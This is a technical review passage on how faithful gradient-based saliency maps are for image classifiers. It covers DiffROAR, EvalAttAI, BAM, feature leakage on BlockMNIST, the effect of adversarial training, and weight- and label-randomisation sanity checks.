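The appendix gives two conflicting accounts of the signed gradient results. According to its introduction to the extra experiments, signed gradients violate assumption (A) for both standard and robust models. But according to the later section on signed gradients, robust perceptrons trained on Fashion MNIST scored above zero at every level below 100%, and for a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, signed gradients did better than unsigned ones when fewer than half the coordinates remained. The later account is probably correct, because it describes particular curves, but neither is strong evidence until someone has checked the data.

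The term "signed" has different meanings in the two studies. Shah and colleagues multiply each slope by the sign of the pixel value, whereas Hooker and colleagues use the slope as it is. The two rankings are the same if every pixel value is positive, but not if the values are centred on zero.

### What a negative score means

A tie can result from an uninformative ranking, redundant data, or an insensitive test. Redundant data and an insensitive test are less likely to explain a score clearly below zero, because such a score requires a consistent difference between the two ends of the ranking.

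Reversing a ranking swaps its top and bottom, which reverses the sign of its DiffROAR score. Ranking DenseNet121's coordinates from the smallest slope to the largest would therefore have scored about +5 at the 20% level and beaten the random ranking. So DenseNet121's gradient contains information about which coordinates are useful for the task, but ranking them from the largest slope to the smallest puts them in the wrong order.

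This doesn't mean the original network relies on the coordinates with small gradients, since it may have combined those with large gradients with others that are missing from the altered images.

The spatial arrangement of the coordinates could also contribute, if the largest slopes are clustered and the smallest are scattered across the image. Shah and colleagues did not match the two selections for clustering. They do note that ImageNet-10 images showing the top 15% and the bottom 15% of coordinates looked alike for standard networks, which suggests that any difference in clustering was modest. Measuring the total variation of the two masks would show how large the difference was.

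The negative scores are also compatible with the small win for squared gradients in the earlier study, because ROAR compares the bottom-ranked pixels with random pixels, while DiffROAR compares them with the top-ranked pixels. Suppose networks reach 60% accuracy on a random tenth of the pixels, 58% on the bottom tenth and 55% on the top tenth. The ranking then beats random in ROAR, because removing its top 90% lowers accuracy by 2 points more than random removal does, but its DiffROAR score is 55 − 58 = −3. The studies also used different versions of ImageNet, and Shah and colleagues ranked colour values separately, so the figures are not directly comparable.

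### Robust networks

The gradients of robust networks did much better. Shah and colleagues made networks robust through adversarial training. For each training image, an eight-step search looks for a small change that makes the network's error as large as possible, and the network then trains on the changed image. A budget, ε, limits either the change to each coordinate or the Euclidean length of the whole change, depending on the version.

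Robust perceptrons scored above zero at every level below 100%. On SVHN, with 10% of coordinates kept, they scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than standard perceptrons. For one network, trained with a budget of 2/255 per coordinate, accuracy was about 40 points higher with the top 5% of coordinates than with the bottom 5%. Robust ResNets also satisfied assumption (A) reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. At the 20% level, adversarial training with a budget of 6/255 raised the scores of DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11 to about 15 points.

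Larger perturbation budgets gave larger DiffROAR scores on all four datasets. This is good evidence that adversarial training causes the improvement, because a chance effect in one training run would not grow steadily with the budget. It also shows that DiffROAR can detect a good gradient ranking on these datasets, so redundancy in the images can't fully explain the standard networks' results.

However, adversarial training produces a different network, so it can't be used to explain one that has already been trained. The robust network was also less accurate on ordinary images in these experiments. Its gradient may be a better guide to how it works, but we can learn little from it about the standard network.

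### EvalAttAI: moving the image along the map

*EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) avoids both removal and retraining. It multiplies an attribution map by 0.1, adds the scaled map to the image, runs the original network on the modified image and repeats. A map scores well if accuracy falls quickly. The baseline is random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

Of six attribution methods tested on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, only the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat the random noise. The other four were integrated gradients, guided backprop, Grad-CAM and gradient × input. The tests used a standard ResNet18, a ResNet18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which treats its weights as probability distributions.

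This is close to what the definition of a gradient would lead us to expect. For a small step ε along a map a, the logit changes by approximately

ε(g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + g_d a_d),

where g is the gradient and d is the number of coordinates. For maps of a given length, the change is largest when a points along the gradient or directly against it. A random map of the same length typically changes the logit by only about 1/√d as much. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a gradient map has about 55 times the effect of equally large noise.

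That calculation assumes that the map keeps its signs and that the noise is equally large. The map's direction also matters. Nielsen and colleagues describe attributions as gradients of the class score, but adding such a gradient should raise the score rather than lower accuracy. The gradient of the training loss would have the right direction. They do not make clear which direction they used, so the size of the gradient's lead is hard to interpret.

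A win in this test confirms that the gradient describes small changes well, which is a weaker claim than assumption (A). In the three-pixel example with the brightened image, the gradient describes small changes exactly, so it would do well in EvalAttAI, yet it gives the lowest rank to the only pixel whose removal changes the prediction.

The same study shows that whether a method beats a random baseline can depend on the test. Nielsen and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Every method except Grad-CAM beat random removal in deletion, but only Grad-CAM beat the random baseline in insertion. The plain gradient of the standard ResNet18 therefore beat a random baseline in deletion and in EvalAttAI but not in insertion.

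They found no general advantage for robust networks. This finding is compatible with the DiffROAR results, although the two seem to conflict, because their robust ResNet was trained on random noise rather than adversarial changes, and they measured the effect of changing pixels slightly rather than how informative the pixels are.

### BAM: comparing regions whose importance is known

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset that let them control which features mattered. They pasted objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes from ten classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. This gave 100,000 images, each with an object label and a scene label. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

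Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance level. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The objects clearly matter more to the first network than to the second. Yang and Kim used this design, known as BAM, to compute three scores:

- The model contrast score is the average importance of the object's pixels for the object network minus their average importance for the scene network.
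- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less importance than the patch of scene it covers.
- The input independence rate is the share of images in which adding a dog-like patch, adjusted so that it barely changes the network's output, changes that region's importance by less than 10%.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best on the second and third scores. The gradient's input dependence rate was well above that of the random control, which was about 50%. On the model contrast score, Grad-CAM did well but the gradient did poorly.

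Baselines that ignore the network or the input help interpret this mixed result. A fixed map gives a region the same importance whatever the image contains, so it would get a perfect input independence rate. Its input dependence rate would be zero, because the object would never get less importance than the scene it covers. The gradient did well on both scores, which a fixed map cannot do. Yang and Kim did not test an edge filter, which could also have done well on the input dependence rate if the pasted objects had fewer edges than the scenes.

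The model contrast score tests most directly whether an attribution depends on the network. An edge filter, the raw image or a fixed map would score zero if evaluated on the same images for both networks, because none of them uses the network. The gradient's low score is therefore its most worrying result in BAM. Yang and Kim scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the object, which may partly explain the low score. A speckled map with a few very high values has a low average almost everywhere, so the averages for the two networks can differ only slightly.

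BAM also averages importance over a whole object, so random variation between pixels largely cancels out, whereas DiffROAR depends on the ranking of individual coordinates. Suppose importance averages 0.52 in a patch of scene and 0.50 in the object that covers it, and that pixels vary independently around these averages, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each region has 1,000 pixels, the scene will almost always have the higher average, and the input dependence rate will be close to 100%. But if we draw one pixel from each region, the scene pixel will rank higher only about 56% of the time. A gradient can therefore rank regions reliably even if it ranks individual pixels poorly.

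### Transformers and language models

All the networks in these experiments were perceptrons or convolutional networks. A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no repeat of the DiffROAR comparison on a vision transformer or a language model, though more recent studies cover parts of it.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including the plain gradient, on faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computing time. It tested them on eight image classifiers, ranging from convolutional networks to several kinds of transformer. The order of the methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, so the 2021 result may not either. The 13 methods did not include a random ranking or a fixed map, so the comparison does not show which of them would beat an uninformed baseline.

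*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares an attribution method designed for vision transformers, not the plain gradient, with random maps on 2,000 images. In an insertion test that restored 224 pixels at a time, the method's area under the score curve was 0.20 higher than that of random maps with the original network and 0.32 higher with a fine-tuned version. These leads are sizeable, but raw areas also depend on how confident a network is. When the experimenters pruned and retrained the network, the lead over random maps grew by 0.03 to 0.05, but the insertion score divided by the network's confidence fell.

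Tests without retraining have the same weakness on transformers as on convolutional networks. *Back to the Baseline* tests a vision transformer with nine fill-in values and 6,000 explanations. The deletion ranking depended on the fill-in value as heavily as it had for ResNet50, and the insertion ranking was less stable than it had been for ResNet50. A lead over random maps is therefore weak evidence when it is measured with a single fill-in value.

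Two other studies are relevant but address different questions. *From What to How* (2025) ranks internal components of CLIP models instead of pixels. A random order performed worst in every setting, and gradient-based methods performed best overall. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that randomising a vision transformer's weights changes its plain gradient, but cautions that this change does not make the gradient faithful.

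*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applies the same test to plain gradients and uniform random scores for language models. It uses Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small and dated by current standards, and also evaluates a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each token (a word or part of one) gets a score between 0 and 1. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, blanks it out otherwise, and measures how much the model's prediction of the next token changes. A second version removes high-scoring tokens instead.

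Huang and Chan found a flaw in earlier versions of this test that affects any random baseline. Uniform random scores average 0.5, so they keep about half of the tokens. A gradient map dominated by one or two tokens might average 0.1 and keep only a tenth. The random scores could do better than the gradient map on the first version of the test simply because they leave more of the text intact.

The proposed remedy raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. This doesn't change the order of the tokens. Uniform random scores raised to the power α average 1/(α + 1), so α = 9 lowers their average to 0.1. Under the corrected test, no method was consistently best at picking out a small set of tokens that preserves the prediction. The proposed method, which combines gradients with attention weights, did well when the test removed the high-scoring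 tokens.

This design makes the comparison with random scores fairer, but it tests the original model on damaged text. Even a clear win for the gradient would not answer the question DiffROAR was designed to test. Repeating DiffROAR on a large language model would mean training it from scratch dozens of times, which is hardly practical. A small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 would be much easier to start with.

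## Finding out why a gradient does no better than a fixed map

Compared with a fixed map, the gradients of standard networks did about as well on Fashion MNIST and worse on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. The reason is hard to find using photographs, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they chose the informative pixels and could move them from image to image.

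### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, and this digit is the image's class. The null block shows a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines, whatever the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top. In photographs, too, the object can be in different places and the background has edges.

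Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. The null block carries no information about the class, so a network this accurate must be using the digit. When Shah and colleagues blanked out the null block, almost every prediction stayed the same. If assumption (A) held, the largest gradients would be on the digit. But in a standard ResNet18 and a standard perceptron, the gradients highlighted both blocks. In robust versions of these networks, they highlighted the digit and almost nothing in the null block.

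Most of this evidence consists of example heatmaps, but it also includes the share of an attribution's top-ranked pixels that fall in the null block, which was much larger for standard networks than for robust ones. Any fixed map averages 50% on this measure over the dataset. The null block is on top in half the images, so a map with a share p of its top pixels in the upper block averages 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. A gradient that scores close to 50% is therefore no better than a fixed map at finding the digit.

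The result does not depend on the choice of digits. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits as separate classes.

### Feature leakage

Their explanation is feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images in the dataset have their informative features. When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient still highlights the top block because the digit is there in other images.

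This predicts that gradients should not mark the null block if the digit never appears in it. In a second version, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always on top. As predicted, the gradients of standard networks trained on these images marked the digit and suppressed the null block. Since the null block looks the same in both versions, its edges alone can't explain why gradients marked it in the first one.

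However, a fixed map of the upper half would do as well as the gradient on BlockMNIST-Top, so the result is not evidence that the gradient can locate a digit. The networks had learned to rely on position. They scored 100% with the digit on top but only about 55% with the digit at the bottom. A ResNet applies the same filters everywhere, but convolutional networks can use the edges of an image to detect position, and in BlockMNIST the digit is always near an edge.

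Shah and colleagues also tested whether standard gradients are poor because they retain some randomness from the network's initial weights. On their four image benchmarks, gradients were at least ten times larger after training than before, and the values before and after were uncorrelated. The problem therefore comes from what training does to the network.

Leakage also affects five other attribution methods: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), guided backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion. On standard networks, these methods marked both blocks of BlockMNIST images. They marked only the digit on BlockMNIST-Top, and they also suppressed the patch on robust networks. The exception in both cases was LRP on the ResNet18, which still highlighted the patch. For some ordinary BlockMNIST images, LRP on the standard ResNet18 highlighted only the patch.

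Occlusion is the most informative of the five because it doesn't use gradients. It covers one small area at a time and records how much the output changes. If covering part of the patch changes the output, the network must respond to the patch to some extent, even though blanking the whole null block rarely changes the predicted class. So at least some of the leakage probably comes from the network, and replacing the gradient with another attribution method would not remove it.

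### What Theorem 1 proves

Shah and colleagues then proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the dataset. Each input has d blocks. One of the first d/2, chosen at random, holds the signal, which is a fixed pattern u* of length 1 multiplied by the label y (+1 or −1). Every block also contains random noise of length at most η, and the last d/2 blocks never contain anything else:

x = (ηg₁, …, yu* + ηg_j, …, ηg_d).

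The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their input is negative, in the limit of infinitely many neurons. The network's output f(x) is an average over neurons, and each neuron's weights together form a vector of length 1. The network's margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) over all inputs x, where y is the label. The proof builds on a result by Chizat and Bach that if gradient descent converges on such a network, it converges to a max-margin solution, which makes the margin as large as possible.

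Theorem 1 says that if η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin solution whose input gradient has the same non-zero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. With ten blocks, the noise must be less than a hundredth of the signal's length. The gradient therefore separates blocks that can carry the signal from blocks that never do, but it does not identify the one that carries it in a given input. (The theorem uses the gradient of the loss, but here that gives the same ranking as the gradient of the output.)

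The solution is easy to write down for the ten-coordinate dataset, in which each block is a single number and there is no noise. Let s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. Two kinds of neuron are enough, and the network computes

f(x) = [max(s + 1, 0) − max(1 − s, 0)] / √96.

Between s = −1 and s = 1, this equals about 0.2s. The network could have represented a more complicated function, but on this range it is a linear model that adds up the first five coordinates. The data lie at the two ends of the range, where the slope changes, but it changes equally for all five coordinates. The gradient ranking is therefore a fixed map, the same for every input, which is why it ties with the fixed map it is compared against.

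Training would lead to such a network, rather than one with a separate detector for each position, because a neuron that adds up all five positions helps classify every input of its class, while a detector for one position helps only when the signal is there. The shared solution has a margin of about 0.20. A network with ten detectors, one for each position and sign, would have a margin below 0.05 if each detector ignored small values.

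The proof makes this precise by averaging weights. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) both add up to 1, so their average response over the five positions is the same. But the first has length 1 and the second only about 0.45. Spreading the weights evenly therefore leaves part of the fixed length available to increase the margin.

### From a possible solution to trained networks

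Theorem 1 shows that such a solution exists. It doesn't rule out other max-margin solutions with different gradients, or cover finite or deeper networks. The evidence for finite networks is experimental. Shah and colleagues trained standard networks with 10,000 hidden neurons on the ten-coordinate dataset, and the networks' gradients gave equal weight to all five possible positions, as the theorem's solution does.

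*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem about what training produces. It applies to inputs that fall into clusters, where the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. After a finite number of steps, gradient descent very probably brings every hidden neuron close to an evenly weighted average of the cluster centres in its class. The gradient of such a network contains all the features of the predicted class in equal amounts, regardless of which one the input shows.

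Li and colleagues' result also needs strong assumptions. The number of input dimensions must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, the initial weights must be tiny, and only the first layer can be trainable. The ten-coordinate dataset falls outside their setting because a coordinate can hold +1 or −1, and those two inputs point in opposite directions. They also studied vulnerability to adversarial changes, not attributions. Still, it is reassuring that two different analyses lead to the same kind of averaging.

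They also found that finer training labels can prevent feature averaging. They prove that each neuron lines up with the centre of one cluster if the labels identify the cluster and not just the class. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, they replaced the last layer of a trained ResNet18 with a small two-layer network. The new network's neurons averaged the features of the merged classes when the ten classes were merged into two, but kept the features separate when it was trained with all ten labels. Finer labels might therefore also reduce feature leakage in gradients. A simple test would be to label BlockMNIST images by both digit and position.

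### Scoring the ten-coordinate example

Shah and colleagues do not report DiffROAR scores for the ten-coordinate dataset, but we can extend the earlier calculation for random, linear and ideal rankings to the theorem's network and the raw input. If a selection contains the signal with probability p, its expected accuracy is (1 + p)/2, so the score is half the difference between p for the top selection and p for the bottom selection.

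The theorem's network ranks the first five coordinates equally, so its gradient gets the same scores as the linear model if we break ties at random.

| Ranking | Chance of signal in top one, bottom one | DiffROAR, one kept | Chance of signal in top five, bottom five | DiffROAR, five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/10, 1/10 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| Weights of a linear model | 1/5, 0 | 10 | 1, 0 | 50 |
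| Gradient of the theorem's network | 1/5, 0 | 10 | 1, 0 | 50 |
| Ideal ranking, signal always first | 1, 0 | 50 | 1, 0 | 50 |
| Raw input, largest absolute value first | 1, 0 | 50 | 1, 0 | 50 |

An evaluator who kept half the coordinates would give the leaking gradient a perfect score. The failure is visible only when the selection is too small to include every place the signal can be. This is a good reason to test small fractions, such as 5% or 10% of an image, even though accuracy is lower there.

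In the last row, the raw input matches the ideal ranking without using any model. Only one coordinate of each input differs from zero, so sorting by absolute value always finds the signal. A perfect DiffROAR score is therefore evidence that a ranking finds informative coordinates, but it doesn't show that the ranking depends on the network.

Gradient × input would also score 50 points at both levels. The product is zero wherever the input is zero, so only the signal remains, provided the network's slope there isn't zero. Multiplying by the input prevents leakage here only because the input is zero everywhere outside the signal. In BlockMNIST the null block contains a patch rather than only zeros, and integrated gradients did mark the patch, even though that method also multiplies by the input when its reference is black.

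### Ties, wins and negative scores

In the ten-coordinate dataset, the signal never appears in half of the positions. The leaking gradient beats a random ranking only because it ranks those positions last. If the signal could appear in any of the ten, an equally leaky network would have the same slope everywhere, and its expected score would be zero at every level. Photographs fall between these two cases, since objects can be almost anywhere but are more often near the middle. If the gradient leaks there too, we should expect it to do slightly better than random and about as well as a fixed map.

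Leakage of this kind fits the Fashion MNIST result reasonably well, but it cannot explain the negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10. A gradient that is equally large at every possible position doesn't show which one holds the signal, but it doesn't rank the signal below the others either.

Leakage combined with saturation can make a gradient do no better than a fixed map. Suppose a network limits each of the first five coordinates to between −0.5 and 0.5, so that 1 counts as 0.5 and −1 as −0.5, and then adds them up. It still classifies every input correctly. If an input's first coordinate is 1, a small change to that coordinate has no effect on the sum, so its slope is zero. The other four positions where the signal could appear hold zeros, which are well within the limits, so their slope is 1. The gradient therefore ranks those four empty positions first and the signal last, tied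 with the five coordinates that never matter.

With one coordinate kept, the top selection never contains the signal, while the bottom one contains it in one case out of six. The score is (0 − 1/6)/2, or about −8 points. With five kept, the top selection contains the signal with probability 1/6 and the bottom one with probability 5/6, so the score is about −33 points. A perfectly accurate network can therefore get a strongly negative DiffROAR score. The cause is the same saturation that gave the brightened pixel a slope of zero in the three-pixel cat classifier. To investigate whether this also happens in the ResNets trained on photographs, one could check whether their gradients are smaller on the object than on places where the object could have been.

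### Is a leaking gradient wrong?

One might reply that the gradient is correct, because a derivative describes how the output would change if the input changed a little. If marks resembling a digit appeared in the null block, the network's output would change, so the gradient should be large there. On this counterfactual reading, the gradient is also clearly right for the theorem's network. Raising any one of the first five coordinates by 0.1 changes the output by the same amount, and the gradient has five equal entries.

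Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but their objection is about how people use attributions. Someone looking at a heatmap usually wants to know which parts of this image led to this prediction. If the null block is highlighted, they would naturally conclude that the network relied on it, which would be false or at least greatly exaggerated.

Both sides are right, but about different questions. Suppose the input's first coordinate is 1 and the rest are zero. Setting the first coordinate to zero lowers the output of the theorem's network from about 0.2 to zero, while setting the second to zero changes nothing, because it was zero already. Yet the output has the same slope in both coordinates. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but not what the prediction depended on. Assumption (A) is about the prediction, so the theorem's network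 violates it even though its gradient is correct.

The counterfactual reading also leaves something unexplained. A network can respond to what might appear elsewhere and still have its largest slope at the actual signal. To see this, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the ten coordinates. The most accurate classifier possible then computes

log(e^(x₁/σ²) + … + e^(x₅/σ²)) − log(e^(−x₁/σ²) + … + e^(−x₅/σ²)).

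For the input with a 1 in the first position, when σ is small, the slope at each of the other four positions is about a quarter of the slope at the first. Those four slopes are legitimate, because a value near −1 at any of these positions would be evidence for the other class. The signal still ranks first, so this classifier's gradient would score the full 50 points with one coordinate kept. Sensitivity to counterfactual changes therefore does not by itself produce a tie with a fixed map. In the theorem's network, the tie comes from equal slopes, which result from the max-margin solution.

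An evaluator who defends a gradient by claiming that it shows how the output would change if the input were different should test that claim directly. On BlockMNIST, the evaluator could draw a faint digit in the null block and check whether the output changes by as much as the gradient predicts. A removal test can't check this, because it measures the effect of taking features away rather than adding them.

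### Why robust training helps

The ten-coordinate dataset also offers a simple explanation for why robust networks have better gradients. Suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. For the input with a 1 in the first position, the attacker can lower all five possible positions by ε, so their sum falls from 1 to 1 − 5ε. The theorem's network relies on this sum and makes a mistake as soon as ε exceeds 0.2. Shah and colleagues trained networks to withstand changes of 0.35, so those networks could not rely on the sum. Their gradients clearly singled out the signal coordinate.

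They propose that such a network has two detectors for each position, one for each sign. A detector stays off until its coordinate passes 1/3, then its output grows in proportion to 3x − 1. For an unaltered input, only the detector at the signal is on, so the gradient is zero everywhere else, which they prove in a short lemma. Under an attack of 0.35, the signal falls to 0.65 and its detector contributes 3 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.95. The other four positions, now at −0.35, contribute 0.05 each to the opposite class, or 0.20 in total, so the prediction is still correct.

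Shah and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that this is a max-margin solution under attack when ε is close to 0.5, but the constants can't be right for the ten-coordinate dataset. At ε = 0.49, the signal contributes 0.53 and the other four positions together contribute 1.88 to the wrong class. Detectors that stay off until 0.5 would avoid this mistake, and the gradient would still mark only the signal. Experiments on networks with 50,000 hidden neurons support the general idea. After adversarial training, neurons that responded mainly to one coordinate had the largest influence on the output, and most neurons had a negative bias, which keeps a detector off for small values.

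In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more general explanation. Realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. They call a small change to an image off-manifold if the result is not realistic. They prove that, for very small noise, a network is insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold.

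Robust training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of change, so it is not obvious why it should favour one. They argue that a network needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to tell classes apart. Reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy, whereas reducing sensitivity to unrealistic changes does not, so sensitivity to unrealistic changes should disappear first.

Experiments with ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 agree with this. As Srinivas and colleagues strengthened robust training, the networks became less sensitive to off-manifold changes, while their sensitivity to realistic changes stayed about the same. With even stronger training, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped sharply. Gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths of robust training.

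Srinivas and colleagues measured how natural a gradient looks by comparing it with a map from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. That map does not depend on the classifier, so a close resemblance is not evidence that the gradient describes the classifier. In a more relevant experiment, inspired by BlockMNIST, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as an uninformative distractor. A standard ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust ResNet18. Leakage may therefore be a matter of degree in standard networks. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces this effect.

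A third explanation concerns sparsity, meaning that only a few pixels have large slopes. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can change a linear output by at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against such attacks therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push many slopes to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, the best solutions approach an optimal classifier that minimises the average sum of absolute slopes plus a measure of complexity. The proof covers two classes and a close variant of ordinary adversarial training, and it requires weight decay of comparable strength.

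In experiments by Lunk and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, robust training made gradients sparser even when the attack budget was small enough to barely affect accuracy. But when they limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, training did not increase Hoyer sparsity, the second of their two measures of sparsity. Networks trained with that kind of limit still suppressed the null block in BlockMNIST, so a general tendency towards sparse gradients probably doesn't fully explain why robust training reduces leakage.

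The ten-coordinate example suggests why both kinds of training might work. If the outputs are scaled so that the signal produces an output of 1, the shared solution needs a slope of 1 at each of five positions. Those slopes add up to 5 and have a Euclidean length of about 2.2. A detector that turns on at 1/3 needs a slope of 1.5 at one position, so both the sum and the length are 1.5. Slopes at empty positions make the network easier to attack under either limit and don't help classify the current input.

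A training method can improve gradients by one measure and make them worse by another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms that adversarial training makes maps sparser and less sensitive to noise added to the image, but finds that they can also become less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Blurring the network's intermediate layers during adversarial training restored much of that stability and kept most of the sparsity, without lowering faithfulness as measured by ROAD.

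## Testing whether an explanation depends on what the network learned

Random rankings, edge filters and fixed maps don't use the network being explained. When a gradient beats them, the advantage probably comes from the network, but it could come from the architecture as well as the learned weights. A convolutional network with random weights also has a gradient that changes with the image, and that gradient might beat a random ranking too. An evaluator who wants to know how much of the advantage comes from learning needs a comparison that keeps the architecture and the image and removes only what training added.

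### Edges from an untrained filter

Adebayo and colleagues use a very small convolutional network to explain how a gradient can show structure without training. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby responses are positive. Neighbouring pixels in a uniform region share the same pattern of positive and negative responses, so they have the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, which changes the gradient there.

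A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the filter's response at each pixel is twice the brightness of the left neighbour, minus the pixel's own brightness, minus half the brightness of the right neighbour. These weights are arbitrary. The row is dark up to pixel 4 and bright from pixel 5 onwards. The responses at pixels 4 and 5 are negative (−0.3 and −1.1) and the rest are positive, so the slopes are as follows.

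| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the output | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three largest slopes all lie within two pixels of the edge, although the filter has learned nothing. If the important pixels in a dataset tend to lie near edges, this gradient will beat a random ranking.

### Replacing the learned weights

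The first test of Adebayo and colleagues compares a method's maps for a trained network before and after random values replace the learned weights. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting nearest the output, which took 17 steps in the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They also tested a small convolutional network and a perceptron on handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST.

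If the map barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't help anyone debug the network, because a working network and a ruined one get nearly the same explanation. For example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backprop to a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

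"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses four measures of similarity between attribution maps. Two are rank correlations, one computed on the signed values and the other on the absolute values. The third, SSIM, compares the local structure of two maps, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a check, the paper compares random noise with the gradient maps of 50 images, and all four measures average within 0.002 of zero. That check doesn't measure how similar two maps would be just because both trace the outlines of the same photograph. Comparing each map with an edge filter's output would help to estimate that similarity.

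The result can depend on whether the values compared are signed or absolute. Suppose a map of four pixels is (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomisation and (4, 3, −2, −1) afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 for the absolute values but only 0.2 for the signed ones. Similarly, the signed correlation for integrated gradients and gradient × input fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute correlation stayed high and the bird in the photograph remained visible, because both methods multiply by the input. Assumption (A) concerns absolute values, so the absolute correlation is the relevant one.

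### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on test images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. This null preserves more than the first one, since the new network was fully trained on the same images. Shuffling removes only the connection between the images and their labels.

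| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backprop | No change | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, picture stays visible | Signs change, digit stays visible |

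Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backprop map, was also unaffected by random weights. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass the tests and that guided backprop and guided Grad-CAM fail.

### How a gradient can pass and still rank pixels badly

As Shah and colleagues point out, plain gradients pass these tests even though retraining experiments suggest they can be no better than a random ranking. The two results are compatible because a randomisation test measures only whether the map changes when the weights change, not whether either map is right.

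A method can pass the weight and label tests without showing which input features matter to the network. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and uses it to draw a heatmap. Changing one weight produces an unrelated map, so the method passes the weight test perfectly. It also passes the label test, since a network trained on other labels has other weights. But it ranks the input features at random, so its expected DiffROAR score is zero.

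In the networks of Shah and colleagues, gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, which amounts to passing a weight randomisation test. The test was fairly strict because the untrained network had the same weights from which training started, whereas Adebayo and colleagues drew new ones. Yet the same gradients did worse than a random ranking on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 when few coordinates remained.

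Feature leakage shows how learning can change a gradient without making it a good guide to a single input. In the ten-coordinate dataset, a random network is unlikely to have the trained network's five equal slopes, so the gradient clearly depends on what the network learned. But the network learned where signals appear across the dataset, not where the signal is in a given input. Passing a randomisation test is therefore weak evidence that a gradient is a good explanation, although a good explanation has to pass, at least on a task where the maps ought to differ.

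### When a good explanation should not change much

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the task can determine the result of the randomisation test. They treat the test as a causal experiment and argue that the tasks used by Adebayo and colleagues confound it. In their experiments on simple custom tasks, some of the earlier failures appeared to come from the tasks rather than the attribution methods.

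This problem arises with handwritten digits, where the background is black in nearly every image. A network trained on shuffled labels therefore has to use the strokes of the digit, just as a properly trained network does, and correct maps for the two networks should overlap heavily. Suppose 150 of an image's 784 pixels belong to the digit, and both maps are zero everywhere else. Even if the two maps are unrelated within the digit, the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.985, so a method that correctly ignores the background would appear to fail the test.

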